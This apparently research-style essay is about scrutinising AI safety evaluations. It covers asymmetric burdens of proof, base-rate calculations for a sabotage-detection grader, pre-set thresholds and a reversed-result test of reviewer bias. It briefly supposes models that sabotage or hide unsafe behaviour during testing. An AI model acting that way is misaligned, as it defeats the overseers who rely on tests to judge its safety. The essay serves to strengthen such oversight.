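Equal scrutiny may be the wrong goal for safety evaluations. If reviewers wrongly accept a reassuring result, people may suffer serious harm, while a false alarm may only delay the company. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the burden of proof "sharply asymmetric" and argues that researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. He proposes commissioning at least one independent, hostile replication of each major claim. He adds that a model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing can be a reason for suspicion.

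Independent checks seem to be rare. In a pilot sample of ten papers on making AI systems safe, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny, and he classified the papers alone, but the confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check lies below 28 per cent.

How closely reviewers should check a result depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as how likely it is. Suppose one model in ten tends to sabotage, and a test detects this 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. An alarm is then wrong 53 per cent of the time (0.09 out of 0.17), while a reassuring result is wrong only 2.4 per cent of the time (0.02 out of 0.83). A reviewer who considered only error rates would check alarms much more closely. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of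 harm and a false reassurance does 100, the expected harm is 0.53 units for each alarm and 2.4 for each reassuring result, so the reassuring results deserve more checking. The expected harms are equal when a false reassurance does about 22 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes a second check is equally good at correcting either error.

The calculation also supports treating alarming and reassuring results equally. The answer depends on how many times worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Nobody can measure that ratio, and the people who would estimate it may want the release. A reviewer who thinks the danger is exaggerated could set it at 10 and justify picking apart every alarm, while one who fears catastrophe could set it at 10,000 and reject any reassuring result, however good the test. Staff would then have little reason to improve their tests, because no evidence could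 satisfy the reviewer.

Much of this conflict disappears if the company separates the quality of a test from the amount of evidence it requires. Whether a grader catches 90 per cent of sabotage does not depend on the stakes, so reviewers can judge it by the same standard whatever the result. The company should account for the stakes when it sets the threshold, before the test is run. In the invented case, the company already leans towards caution by requiring 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) similarly argues for setting criteria in advance, because this forces an organisation to state how it weighs blocking a safe system against allowing a risky one.

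A fixed threshold can still hide unequal treatment. One of *STREAM*'s sample texts, about a test of laboratory troubleshooting, treats a score below 60 per cent as strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A higher score is treated as only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and leads to further testing. This may be reasonable for an easy test, since a model that fails it probably cannot do the harder real task. But because only high scores lead to a second test, the overall process leans towards finding models safe. A company could correct this by also retesting a random share of the low scores.

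Applying the same standard can take different amounts of time. Reading 15 flagged transcripts takes two and a half hours and reading 60 unflagged ones takes ten, but the purpose of both is to find out whether the grader was wrong.

### How a developer could measure its own bias

A developer can measure its own reviewers' rating gap with a reversed-result test. In the invented case, one version of the report would show no sabotage in 500 episodes and the other would show 15 cases. Reviewers would rate the quality of the sabotage test from 1 to 7.

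Each version needs *n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² reviews, where *d* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings of the same version vary. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* uses the same formula for comparing two ways of teaching. It gives 393 instead of 392 for the smallest gap below because it rounds less.

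| Gap in standard deviations | Reviews per version | Total reviews | Hours at two per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 252 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 350 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | 1,568 |

If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, half a standard deviation is 0.75 points. Twenty reviewers could provide 126 reviews by reading six or seven reports each, with a random mix of reassuring and alarming versions. Reviews by the same person are not independent, so the analysis has to allow for some reviewers being stricter than others. To detect a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, the same reviewers would need to read about 39 reports each, which few companies would accept. AI reviewers could do it in an afternoon, but their gap would not show how large the gap is among human staff.

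The developer can also plant the same error in both versions, such as a grader that never receives the end of each transcript, and count how many reviewers report it. If 60 per cent report it in the alarming version and 40 per cent in the reassuring one, about 97 reviews per version would usually be enough to detect the difference, according to the formula for proportions in *Statistical primer*.

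The average gap can be zero even when two groups have opposite biases, for example if product engineers favour the reassuring version and safety researchers favour the alarming one. The developer should therefore ask reviewers beforehand which result they expect and which they would prefer, and calculate the gap separately for each group. Each group then needs as many reviews as the table gives for the whole test.

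The test also must not affect real decisions. If a false report of 15 sabotage cases reached the people planning a release, they might act on it. The developer could use reports on models it has already withdrawn, tell reviewers at the start of the year that some reports will be trials, and reveal each trial as soon as the reviews are in. Reviewers might then dismiss a real alarm as another trial. To prevent this, the developer could require them to treat every alarm as real until told otherwise, and include as many trials with reassuring results as with alarming ones.
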